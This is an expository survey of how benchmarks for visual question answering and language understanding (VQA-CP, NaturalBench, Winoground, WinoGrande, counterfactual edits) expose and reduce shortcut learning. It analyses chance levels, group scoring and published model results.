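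They first merged the training and validation items and grouped them by question type and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if the dog is black. An algorithm then assigned whole groups to training or test until the test set had about a third of the data. It chose training groups that covered as many of the test set's words as possible. In the version made from VQA v2, 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training. "White" and "black" are common answers to "What color" questions in training, but "red" is the most common answer in the test set.

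This rearrangement also undoes much of the earlier balancing. The two items of a complementary pair have different answers, so they belong to different groups, and one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

On the version made from VQA v2, a blind model scored 16.0%, down from 43.0% on VQA v2 itself, and MCB scored 36.3%, down from 59.7%. MCB scored 41.0% on yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the priors it had learned were leading it to wrong answers. Some of the overall drop may have another cause, since a model that has never seen "red" as the answer to a type of question has to transfer the word from elsewhere, which is harder than ignoring a prior.

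### High scores without better vision

By 2020, researchers had developed many methods to improve scores on VQA-CP. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed that a model could raise its score without getting better at using images, simply by avoiding the answers it saw most often in training. This works because whole groups go to one side of the split, so answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa.

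To demonstrate this, they counted how often each answer occurred with each question type in training, then drew answers at random, weighted by the inverse of those counts. If "no" was nine times as common as "yes", the method answered "yes" nine times as often as "no". It used neither the image nor the rest of the question. They also barred a standard model from giving its top-ranked answer. The table compares the results on the VQA-CP test set with those on 8,000 items held out from the training data, where the priors are unchanged.

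| Percent correct on yes/no questions | Held-out training items | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 79.5 | 43.0 |
| Standard model, first choice barred | 44.1 | 82.4 |
| Random answers with inverted weights | 55.4 | 83.3 |

The best published method in their comparison scored 72.8% on the test's yes/no questions, about ten points less than random guessing with inverted weights.

Two common practices made the problem worse. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings by looking at test scores, which favored settings that happened to invert the priors. They also checked performance under normal conditions by retraining on VQA v2, where the damage hardly showed because more balanced answers left less of a prior to invert. One of Teney and colleagues' own methods raised the overall test score from 38.8% to 55.4%. On held-out items, that trained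 model scored 10.5 points below the standard one, but after retraining on VQA v2 the loss was only 2.7 points.

Teney and colleagues wanted to keep VQA-CP, but recommended testing the same trained model on both held-out and test items and focusing on questions with answers other than "yes", "no" or a number. Inverted guessing got only 0.02% of those questions right.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found a similar problem with two methods that train a model to rely on the image regions people consider important. These methods raised a standard model's accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. Training the model to rely on irrelevant regions instead gave 48.0% and 49.2%, and random regions worked just as well. Even a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero reached 48.9% when applied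 to 1% of the data. All these methods lowered accuracy on the training data, probably because they weakened the model's reliance on its priors without improving its use of the image.

### Shortcuts that use the picture

Both VQA v2 and VQA-CP target clues in the question. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched VQA v2 for simple rules that could also use the image. Their program listed the words in each question and the objects a detector had found in the photograph, then looked for combinations that often went with one answer. One rule was that if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket, the answer is "tennis". It was right for 99% of the 291 validation items it applied to. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when there is a soccer field behind the tennis player.

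The program found about 1.1 million overlapping rules, and around 90% of them combined words with objects. Together, the rules scored 42.3% on the validation set, close to a blind model's 44.1%. Balancing the dataset by searching for photographs is unlikely to remove a rule like the one about rackets, because photographs of a racket next to another sport are as hard to find as photographs of unusually colored bananas.

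Dancette and colleagues then collected the 63,298 validation items on which every applicable rule was wrong. A standard model scored 63.5% on the whole validation set but 33.9% on these items. The items may be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording, so shortcut use may not explain the whole gap. Seven methods designed to reduce bias changed the score on these items by −1.7 to +0.5 points, although one of them had added 19 points on VQA-CP.

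Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, widened the test to nine kinds of clue. These included the question type, the word with the highest PMI for the answer (such as "banana" for "yellow"), objects in the image, and combinations of these. For each kind, they built a test set of items whose answers were rare given the clue. A method that gained ten points on VQA-CP lost one point on average across the nine sets. LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and text, outperformed every other model in the comparison on all nine. It averaged 53.7% on these sets, compared with 72.2% on ordinary test items.

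### Current models on VQA v2

Pre-training on far larger collections has since raised scores well above those of 2017. *Molmo2* (2026), which presents a family of open vision-language models, reports these results on the VQA v2 validation set, where MCB had scored about 59%:

| Model | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.0 |
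| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.1 |

This ranking is weak evidence of which model sees best. Gemini 3 Pro comes last here but has the highest average across all the image benchmarks in the same comparison. Answer format is a likely reason, because VQA v2 gives credit only for answers that match the annotators' short ones, and a model trained on this kind of dataset can learn the expected style. *ReasonVQA* (2025) found that exact matching on its own questions penalized free-form answers that were often not entirely wrong, such as "very high" where the expected answer was "390 meters".

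Priors still cause some mistakes. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorted errors on a sample of 2,000 VQA v2 items by type and attributed 20.4% of those made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prior bias, compared with 4.2% for the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. The paper did not repeat the classification to check the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. The larger model made fewer errors overall, and its stronger knowledge of what is usual may explain why a larger share of them came from prior bias.

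## Linked groups of images, videos and questions

A complementary pair stops a model from answering using the question alone, but the image alone can still reveal the answer, as edited scenes might have done in the clipart dataset. Dataset builders can remove this shortcut too by asking a second question about the same two images, with the answers reversed. The two images and two questions then make a group of four items.

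### Two images, two questions

Take a photograph of a running dog and one of a sleeping dog, with these questions:

| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dog running? | yes | no |
| Is the dog asleep? | no | yes |

A blind model gives the same answer to a question for both photographs, so it gets one item right in each row. A model that looks only at the photograph gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets one item right in each column. Both models score 50% on single items and never get a whole group right. The entropy of the answer is 1 bit given only the question or only the photograph, and 0 given both.

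The design doesn't stop rules that use both parts, such as the one about rackets and tennis in VQA v2. Builders can make such rules less useful by choosing two images that contain the same objects.

The chance levels depend on how many items have to be right together. If a model tosses a fair coin for every item, it gets

- one item right with probability 1/2,
- one question right for both images with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4,
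- all four items right with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 6.25%.

A blind model with fixed answers scores zero on the last two. If a blind model instead answers at random, saying "yes" to the first question with probability *p* each time, it gets both images right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. The same holds for the second question, so a blind model gets at most 1/16 of the groups right on average. A model that strongly favors one answer will usually score less than that, which is why some real models do worse than coin tosses.

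These numbers assume that the model gets the four items separately. If it got them together and could use the fact that the answers alternate, only two ways to fill in the table would be possible, and a guess would be right half the time.

### Why matching tasks have other chance levels

*Winoground* (2022) tests models on groups of two images and two captions. The captions in a group use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores how well each of the four image–caption pairs matches, rather than answering yes or no.

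Call the numbers for the two correct combinations *r*₁ and *r*₂. Let *w*₁ be the number for the first image with the wrong caption, and *w*₂ the number for the second image with the wrong caption. Winoground has three scores:

- The text score requires each image to match its own caption better than the other caption: *r*₁ > *w*₁ and *r*₂ > *w*₂.
- The image score requires each caption to match its own image better than the other image: *r*₁ > *w*₂ and *r*₂ > *w*₁.
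- The group score requires all four inequalities.

With random numbers, the text score and the image score each have a chance level of 1/4. The group score requires both correct combinations to rank above both wrong ones. There are six equally likely ways to choose the top two of the four combinations, and only one is right, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%.

This is much higher than 1/16 because the four comparisons reuse the same four numbers. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ exceed the numbers they are compared with for the text score, they are probably large, and in two thirds of cases they also exceed the numbers in the other two comparisons. With yes/no questions, guessing two answers correctly doesn't make the other two more likely to be correct. A group score of 12% is therefore nearly twice the chance level for yes/no questions but below the chance level for a matching task.

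Winoground is hard for reasons besides word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the groups needed complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual or barely grammatical text. People's group score was 93% on the groups tagged as symbolic, but only 41% on those tagged as depending on pragmatics, meaning what a speaker would normally intend by the words.

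### NaturalBench: finding the pair first and the question second

*NaturalBench* (2024) reversed VQA v2's order of work. Its builders first found two similar photographs and then had a language model write questions that tell them apart. The procedure was as follows:

1. The builders took photographs that already had captions from two public collections, Flickr30K and DOCCI. CLIP, a model that rates how well an image and a text match, rated the combinations. A pair of photographs became a candidate if CLIP got at least one of the four Winoground comparisons wrong, for example by matching a photograph better with the other one's caption. For Flickr30K, a second model, BLIP-2, also had to fail.
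2. Annotators threw out pairs in which one caption fitted both photographs. This removed about 800 of the 2,000 Flickr30K pairs.
3. GPT-4 received the two captions, without the photographs, and wrote one question with the answers "yes" and "no" and another with the answers "no" and "yes". With a different prompt, it wrote multiple-choice questions with two options.
4. Two annotators looked at each photograph with each question and chose between the two answers and "Unanswerable". An item stayed only if both agreed on the correct answer. Otherwise GPT-4 could try again, up to three times.

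The last step is needed because captions omit details. For one pair of photographs, GPT-4 generated the question "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?", but the answer was "yes" for both.

The English part has 7,600 items in 1,900 groups. Unlike in VQA v2, each question is also paired with another question. The check took annotators about 500 hours at $14 an hour, or about $7,000 in total, which is less than a dollar per item.

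To test for language priors, NaturalBench trained GPT-3.5 on half of the benchmark's questions and answers, without the images, and tested it on the other half. This blind model never beat chance on NaturalBench, but it scored well above chance when the same test was run on six older benchmarks. In MME, one of the six, it could learn that the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of furniture?" is always "no".

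The next table shows how much the score depends on which answers must be correct together. The last column is the item score to the fourth power, which is the expected group score if a model's four answers were independent.

| Percent correct | Single items | Both images for a question | Both questions for an image | Group | Group, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
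| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| BLIP-2 (3B) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Coin tosses | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The newest models in these results, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Current models are much more capable, so the gap between models and people has probably narrowed.

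BLIP-2 beat coin tosses on single items but got only a third as many groups right. It must often have repeated an answer. How often follows from the first two columns. When a model gives both photographs the same answer, exactly one of the two is right, so the item score equals the share of pairs with both right plus half the share with repeated answers. Therefore

share of repeated answers = 2 × (item score − score for both images)

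This gives 84% for BLIP-2, 59% for LLaVA-1.5 and 25% for o3, whereas independent errors would produce 49%, 43% and 24%. The older models therefore repeated themselves far more than their error rates explain, as a model that follows the question's wording would. o3's rate is almost the same as independent errors would produce, so ordinary mistakes on single items could explain its 55%, though some bias could still be hidden, as in the edited image pairs.

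The builders also made each model give different answers for the two photographs. They did this by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers and moving the threshold for choosing between them. GPT-4o's score for both images rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 38.6% to 86.2%. These gains are large even though the chance level also rises, from 1/4 to 1/2, since only the order of the two answers is left to guess. In most of the pairs that GPT-4o failed, its probabilities apparently reflected a relevant difference between the photographs, but a bias toward an answer such as "yes" or "B" outweighed it.

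For whole groups, the threshold was set so that two of the four items got each answer. This raised GPT-4o's group score from 40.5% to 75.6%. The chance level is then 1/6, for the same reason as in Winoground. Scores obtained this way are useful for diagnosis but aren't fair test results, because setting the thresholds depends on knowing which items belong together.

### Pairs of nearly identical videos

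Videos offer more shortcuts, because a single frame often shows what is going on and a model may never need to follow the movement. In *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025) built about 55,000 multiple-choice items from nine sources, including first-person recordings, robot experiments and tests of intuitive physics from cognitive science. Each item has a partner with the same question, a very similar video and the opposite answer. The pairing was automatic, according to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* for the benchmark.

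A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both videos. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that relies on the question or on what the two videos have in common scores lower. However, each pair has only one question, so the design lacks the second safeguard of the two-by-two groups, and a model can still use any systematic difference between the two videos that is irrelevant to the question.

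People scored 92.9%. The best open model in 2025 scored 40.2%, the score expected if a model had to get two independent answers right and had a 63% chance on each. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) report a best score of 58.1%, reached by two of their own models. The best of the other open models they tested, PLM-8B, scored 49.0%, and one small model, VideoLLaMA3-2B, scored 23.1%, just below chance. They tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the largest current models may well do better.

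Kim and colleagues also looked into why models fail on such pairs. They found that a simple classifier could identify a clip's relative speed in 87% of cases from the output of a video encoder, the component that turns a video into numbers. But a language model trained on the same encoder's output with ordinary captions and questions got only about 34% of the speed questions right, which is chance level with three possible answers. It gave the same answer to a clip and a version with altered speed 89% of the time. The encoder's output contained the speed information, but the model didn't use it, probably because ordinary training questions rarely require it.

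To fix this, they added altered clips to the training data. A program played clips backwards, mirrored them or changed their speed, and set the new answers to match. These examples made up only about 6% of the training data, but accuracy on the speed questions rose to 93%. They also trained two models on equal numbers of examples. The first model's data included each scene at most once, while the second's included different versions of the same scene with different answers. On new pairs of clips with unfamiliar speeds, the first model answered both questions correctly for 84.4% of pairs and the second for 96.7%. This tests complementary pairs as training data more cleanly than VQA v2 allowed, because the amount of data and the mix of answers were the same for both models, though it covers only a narrow kind of question.

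### Images in which a familiar fact is false

Like VQA v2, NaturalBench depends on existing photographs, so it cannot reach the strongest priors. Builders can reach them by editing or generating images.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) applied this idea to counting. In one of its images, the Adidas logo has four stripes instead of the usual three, and the model has to count them. A model that answers from memory always fails, because the builders chose images for which the remembered answer is wrong. Leading models of the time counted correctly in only about 17% of cases across logos, animals, game boards and other familiar subjects.

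A set of only such images therefore also has the weakness of VQA-CP, because a model could gain by avoiding the usual answer. On counting questions it would still have to find the right number, but if most edits add or remove one part, "one more than usual" is a good guess. Including the unedited image and requiring both answers to be right removes that advantage.

A model may score low on these images because it counts poorly, not because it relies on memory. Some models struggle to count thin stripes on any logo, and testing them on the unedited logo doesn't reveal this, since they can answer correctly without counting. A better control is an unfamiliar object with the same number of similar parts. If a model counts four stripes correctly on an invented logo but answers "three" for the altered Adidas logo, its memory of the original is the likely cause.

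Newer models still have the problem to some degree. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language models as often following linguistic cues over what the image shows.

### What else lowers a group score

A low group score looks like evidence of shortcuts, but several other things produce one. The simplest is that errors multiply. If a model gets each item right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a group of *k* items right with probability *p*ᵏ:

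| Single items right | Pairs right | Groups of four right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% |

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark, is designed to measure how consistently models answer linked prompts. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and got at least one prompt right in every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18, the gap between getting a family right at least once and getting it right consistently was 80 points.

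Unlike complementary pairs, these families group variants that a model should handle whether or not their answers differ, so a failure is little evidence about language priors. The size of the drop is also unsurprising. The measure's name, "family pass^4", suggests that a model must succeed four times, and four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time would all be right 88.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues want to know whether a user can rely on a model, so the reason for a failure matters less to them than to a benchmark builder who wants to know whether the model is using a shortcut.

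Failures of visual perception are another cause. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. Similar images are also harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones. To measure the difference, NaturalBench had GPT-4 write questions for randomly paired Flickr30K photographs and compared the group scores with those for the pairs that CLIP and BLIP-2 had confused.

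| Group score in percent | Confusable pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 15.2 | 80.7 |
| InternLM-XC2-7B | 29.0 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.3 | 72.5 |

Both columns use the same kind of group and the same scoring, so the two-by-two design alone can't explain why NaturalBench is hard. Most of the difficulty comes from the choice of photographs. That choice may also make the benchmark harder for some models than for others, because many of the open models tested use a version of CLIP to process images and may share the blind spots used to select the pairs.

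A model's score can also depend on the language of the questions. DeepSeek-VL-7B got 0.6% of the groups right in the Hindi part of NaturalBench and 29.0% after ChatGPT translated the same questions into English. The images were the same, so the low Hindi score mainly reflects the model's weak Hindi.

Label errors compound across a group, just as a model's mistakes do. If 5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and the errors fall at random, a perfect model would score 95% on single items but only 81% on groups of four, because all four labels in a group must be correct. Such error rates are plausible for difficult material. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, which found flaws in all six, such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. These flaws made leading models look substantially worse than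 they were.

NaturalBench should have far fewer labeling errors, since two annotators had to agree on every item. The separate group who took the test disagreed with the recorded answer on 2.5% of items, including cases where they made a mistake themselves. Still, they missed 7.9% of the groups. A model that gets about 92% of groups right therefore matches human performance, and any further gain may depend as much on the labels as on the model.

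## Texts changed minimally so that the label changes

Complementary pairs are easier to make from text than from photographs, because a writer can often reverse the right answer by changing one word. Experts, crowdworkers and, more recently, language models have written such pairs. Researchers disagree about whether the pairs are good for training models or only for testing them.

### Twin sentences

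Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed a test of common sense made of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The sentences in each pair, now usually called twins, contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two people or things. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test is named after Terry Winograd, who published a similar example in 1972 in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated violence".

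As with any complementary pair, a model that ignores the changed word gets one of the two sentences wrong. But a model can still use the changed word and ignore most of the rest. Levesque and colleagues warn against pairs like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and the same sentence with "carcinogenic" in place of "pregnant". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a model can match the word to the noun without using the rest of the sentence. Weaker associations can also reveal the answer. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a model can guess that "it" is the racecar because racecars are associated with speed. Levesque and colleagues suggest replacing the racecar with a delivery truck, or using people's names, which have no such associations.

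The writer must also make sure that both answers are obvious to people. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", the winner must be Bill, but if "jealous" is changed to "pleased", either man could have won.

Nobody won a prize in the first public contest, where the best entry scored 58%, according to the official web page, also titled *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. By 2019, language models were scoring around 90% on versions of the challenge. Its main collection had only 273 items, and a later check had found word associations like the one about the racecar in 13.5% of them.

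### Collecting twins from crowdworkers

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, set out to build a much larger collection. Writing twins from scratch is hard, and they expected that crowdworkers would fall back on repeating themselves. They therefore imposed these rules:

- The worker got a random article from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and picked a word from it that both twins had to contain. Words like "the" and "of" did not count.
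- Each twin had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the two had to share at least 70% of their words.
- The twins had to be about two people of the same gender or two physical objects, with some contrast between them.

In one pair, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school". Changing "less" to "more" changes the answer from Robert to Samuel. Sakaguchi and colleagues say the prompt words made the sentences much more varied in pilot runs, but give no figures.

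Three other workers then checked each question. A question stayed in the dataset if most of them chose the intended answer, if they found one option clearly more plausible, and if the words around the pronoun did not give the answer away. Of 77,000 questions, 68% passed. At $0.40 per pair of twin questions and $0.03 per check, a valid question cost about $0.43 in wages.

Some shortcuts remained. In one pair of twin sentences, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one twin and dull in the other. A model can resolve "them" in both by matching the positive word to the toy the monkey likes and the negative word to the other toy, so requiring both answers to be right does not prevent this shortcut. Sakaguchi and colleagues found such patterns with AFLite, a program that removes items a simple classifier can solve.

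The filter judged each question separately, so it often removed one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the 12,282 remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. The development set fits the higher figure, since only 568 of its 1,267 questions have a twin within the set.

RoBERTa, the best model in the 2019 tests, scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, compared with 94.0% for people. It scored 50.0%, which is chance, when given only the words around the pronoun.

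### Requiring both twins to be right

Researchers had usually scored twins as separate items. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead used the group score, which counts a pair as correct only if both twins are answered correctly, so the chance level is 25%. The paper tested a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande, both on full sentences and on two kinds of fragment that don't give a person enough information to answer. One kind removed the two candidate nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the other kept only the part with the pronoun. The last column below shows the group score expected if the model's errors on the two twins were independent.

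| Percent correct | Single items | Both twins | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd challenge, full sentence | 89.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Winograd challenge, candidates removed | 60.7 | 40.4 | 36.9 |
| Winograd challenge, pronoun part only | 64.9 | 33.9 | 42.1 |
| WinoGrande, full sentence | 71.5 | 58.5 | 51.1 |
| WinoGrande, candidates removed | 53.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |
| WinoGrande, pronoun part only | 53.1 | 22.3 | 28.2 |

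Elazar and colleagues argue that scoring twins separately had made models look better than they were. But the fall from 89.7% to 79.4% is about what independent mistakes would produce, and the fall on WinoGrande is smaller than that, so neither is evidence of shortcuts. The runs with incomplete sentences are better evidence, because the model solved 40% of the Winograd pairs from text that did not show which noun was which. Memorization may explain part of this result. The model solved the trophy sentence in both incomplete forms, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa's web training data contained this famous example.

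Elazar and colleagues also tested models that had not been trained on any twins. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun, hid the word that differs between the twins and had the model choose between the two options, as in "the trophy is too ___" with "large" and "small". The best model on WinoGrande, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 58.7% of single items right but only 20.8% of pairs, which is below chance. It must have picked the same word for both twins in about 76% of pairs, compared with the 48% that independent errors would produce, so it seems to have mostly favored one of the two words. Elazar and colleagues concluded that much of the progress came from training on large sets of twins, and recommended using WinoGrande only for testing.

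Later models did much better with little or no such training. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on individual WinoGrande items after seeing a few examples.

### Revising existing reviews and sentences

Workers can start from existing items instead of writing twins from scratch. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave crowdworkers a text and a new label. The workers had to revise the text so that the new label was right and the text still made sense, without changing anything unnecessarily. Kaushik and colleagues call the original and revised texts together counterfactually augmented data.

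They applied this to film reviews, labeled positive or negative, and to SNLI. A worker could make a negative review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of three stars out of ten to eight. The rest of the review stayed the same, including any mention of the genre. In the original data, "horror" predicted a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. After the revision, each word occurs about equally often with both labels, so it no longer predicts either.

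SNLI has three labels, so each original pair needs two new versions. Workers made these once by editing the hypothesis and once by editing the premise. The first three rows below are real examples. The last two are invented to show how a worker could edit the premise.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | contradiction (original) |
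| unchanged | The man wears bifocals. | neutral |
| unchanged | The man wears glasses. | entailment |
| An older man raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | neutral |
| An older man without glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | entailment |

Editing the hypothesis still leaves cues that a hypothesis-only model can use. In the first three rows, for example, "no" occurs only in the contradiction. Editing the premise instead removes these cues, because the same hypothesis then occurs with all three labels, so the model gets exactly one of the three right.

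The results show this difference. Kaushik and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on the original pairs and on both kinds of edits:

| Percent correct, hypothesis only | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all of SNLI | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
| Trained on 8,300 original pairs | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| Trained on 8,300 original and edited pairs | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
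| Most common label | 34.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

The 15.4% follows from the design. When the model predicts the original label, which it does 69% of the time, it is wrong on both versions with an edited premise. The other 31% of the time, it predicts one of the two new labels and gets one version right and one wrong, so its accuracy should be 31%/2, or 15.5%. On edited hypotheses, however, the same model scored 53.2%, well above chance, so the hypotheses workers revised still contained many of the usual clues.

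Kaushik and colleagues emphasize the drop from 69% to 44% on the original pairs. Part of that drop comes from using less training data. With equal amounts of data, the drop is from 60.2% to 44.0%.

BERT, which received both sentences, also gained from the edits. After training on 8,300 original pairs, it scored 44.6% on edited premises. Training on the same number of pairs, but with original and edited ones mixed, raised that score to 64.6% and lowered the score on the original test by about four points. Even training on all of SNLI gave only 54.3% on edited premises.

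After training on 1,700 original film reviews, BERT scored 87.4% on original reviews and 82.2% on revised ones. A smaller network trained from scratch fell from 79.3% to 55.7%, little better than guessing.

Revising took workers about five minutes per review and four per sentence. They earned $0.65 for each revision. Three other workers checked each revised SNLI pair for $0.15 each, so an SNLI revision cost about $1.10 in total. The whole project cost $10,778.

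### Are the edits good training data?

Kaushik and colleagues presented the edits mainly as a way to train better models. To test this, they trained models on film reviews and evaluated them on texts from other sources. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews when trained on 3,400 original and revised reviews, and 80.0% when trained on 3,400 originals. It gained about four points each on Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. Four other kinds of model also improved in eleven of twelve comparisons.

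For NLI, earlier experiments with these edits tested models only on SNLI and on the edits themselves. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested on a different dataset, MNLI. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on equally large random samples of SNLI, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. The edits helped when added to the 1,700 originals, but an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs helped just as much.

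One likely reason is that edited texts repeat most of the wording of their originals, so each edited pair exposes a model to less new language. The dataset with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size.

Edits could still be worthwhile if they were much cheaper than new items, as Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (cited by Huang and colleagues) found for reading-comprehension questions. But in a comparison by Bowman and colleagues, annotators took three to four minutes per prompt whether they wrote NLI sentences from scratch or edited pre-filled text.

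Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that an edit teaches a model that the changed words matter and the unchanged words do not. This is useful when the unchanged part contains only artifacts, but it usually contains other relevant words too. In one example, the premise is that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. A worker can turn the entailment "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all workers change the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, and a model learns to ignore it.

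Any feature that workers leave unchanged also loses its connection with the label, whether it is an artifact or real evidence. Suppose a feature has an average value of +1 in items with label A and −1 in items with label B, and workers edit each item to change its label but not the feature. Then half of the items labelled A are originals, with an average of +1, and half are edited from B, with an average of −1. The overall average is 0, and the same holds for label B. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that edits covering too few of the relevant features can be worse than no edits.

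They then checked this on the edited SNLI pairs. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type. The control was 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The columns show how well each model did on different types of edits:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
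| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on word replacements or insertions did best on the type of change they were trained on and mostly did worse than the control on other types. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on changed negations by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements carried over better to other types, probably because the category includes many kinds of change.

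Mixing more types of edits improved accuracy on MNLI even when the amount of data stayed the same. But replaced words, replaced phrases and insertions make up 84% of the edits workers write, and collecting more edits seems to add little variety. Training on edits gave higher MNLI accuracy than training on ordinary SNLI data when there were fewer than about 2,000 training pairs, but lower accuracy when there were more. The benefit also depended on the model. BERT did about equally well with either kind of data, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary data.

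Both sides can be right, because the gains on new sources were for film reviews and the failures were for NLI and reading comprehension. A review expresses its opinion in many places, so a worker has to change many relevant words to reverse it, while in NLI changing one word is often enough. Edits to reviews would therefore cover more of the relevant words, though still far from all of them. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 26%.

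Later work on film reviews supports the idea that variety matters more than small changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings training on these rewrites worked better than training on the human edits. *CREST* (2023) found that human edits improved accuracy on every other source it tested, and that adding machine-written edits equal to 4% of the original reviews helped more. Accuracy on other sources began to fall when the machine-written edits reached 85%, but rose again when every review had an edited version.

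### Contrast sets: expert edits for testing

The objections to training on edited texts apply much less to testing. Training data must cover most of the relevant features, or a model learns to ignore the rest, but even one kind of edit in a test can show that a model ignores the feature being changed. Huang and colleagues still recommended edited items for tests.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the people who build a dataset should also edit some of its test items. The builders list the abilities the dataset is meant to test, then change items in small ways that bear on those abilities and usually change the answer. Each original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The training data stay the same, so a model can still learn their artifacts, but the artifacts help it less on the test. Gardner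 and colleagues preferred experts to crowdworkers because experts know what the dataset is for. They also avoided checking edits against a model, because doing so could tailor the test to that model's weaknesses.

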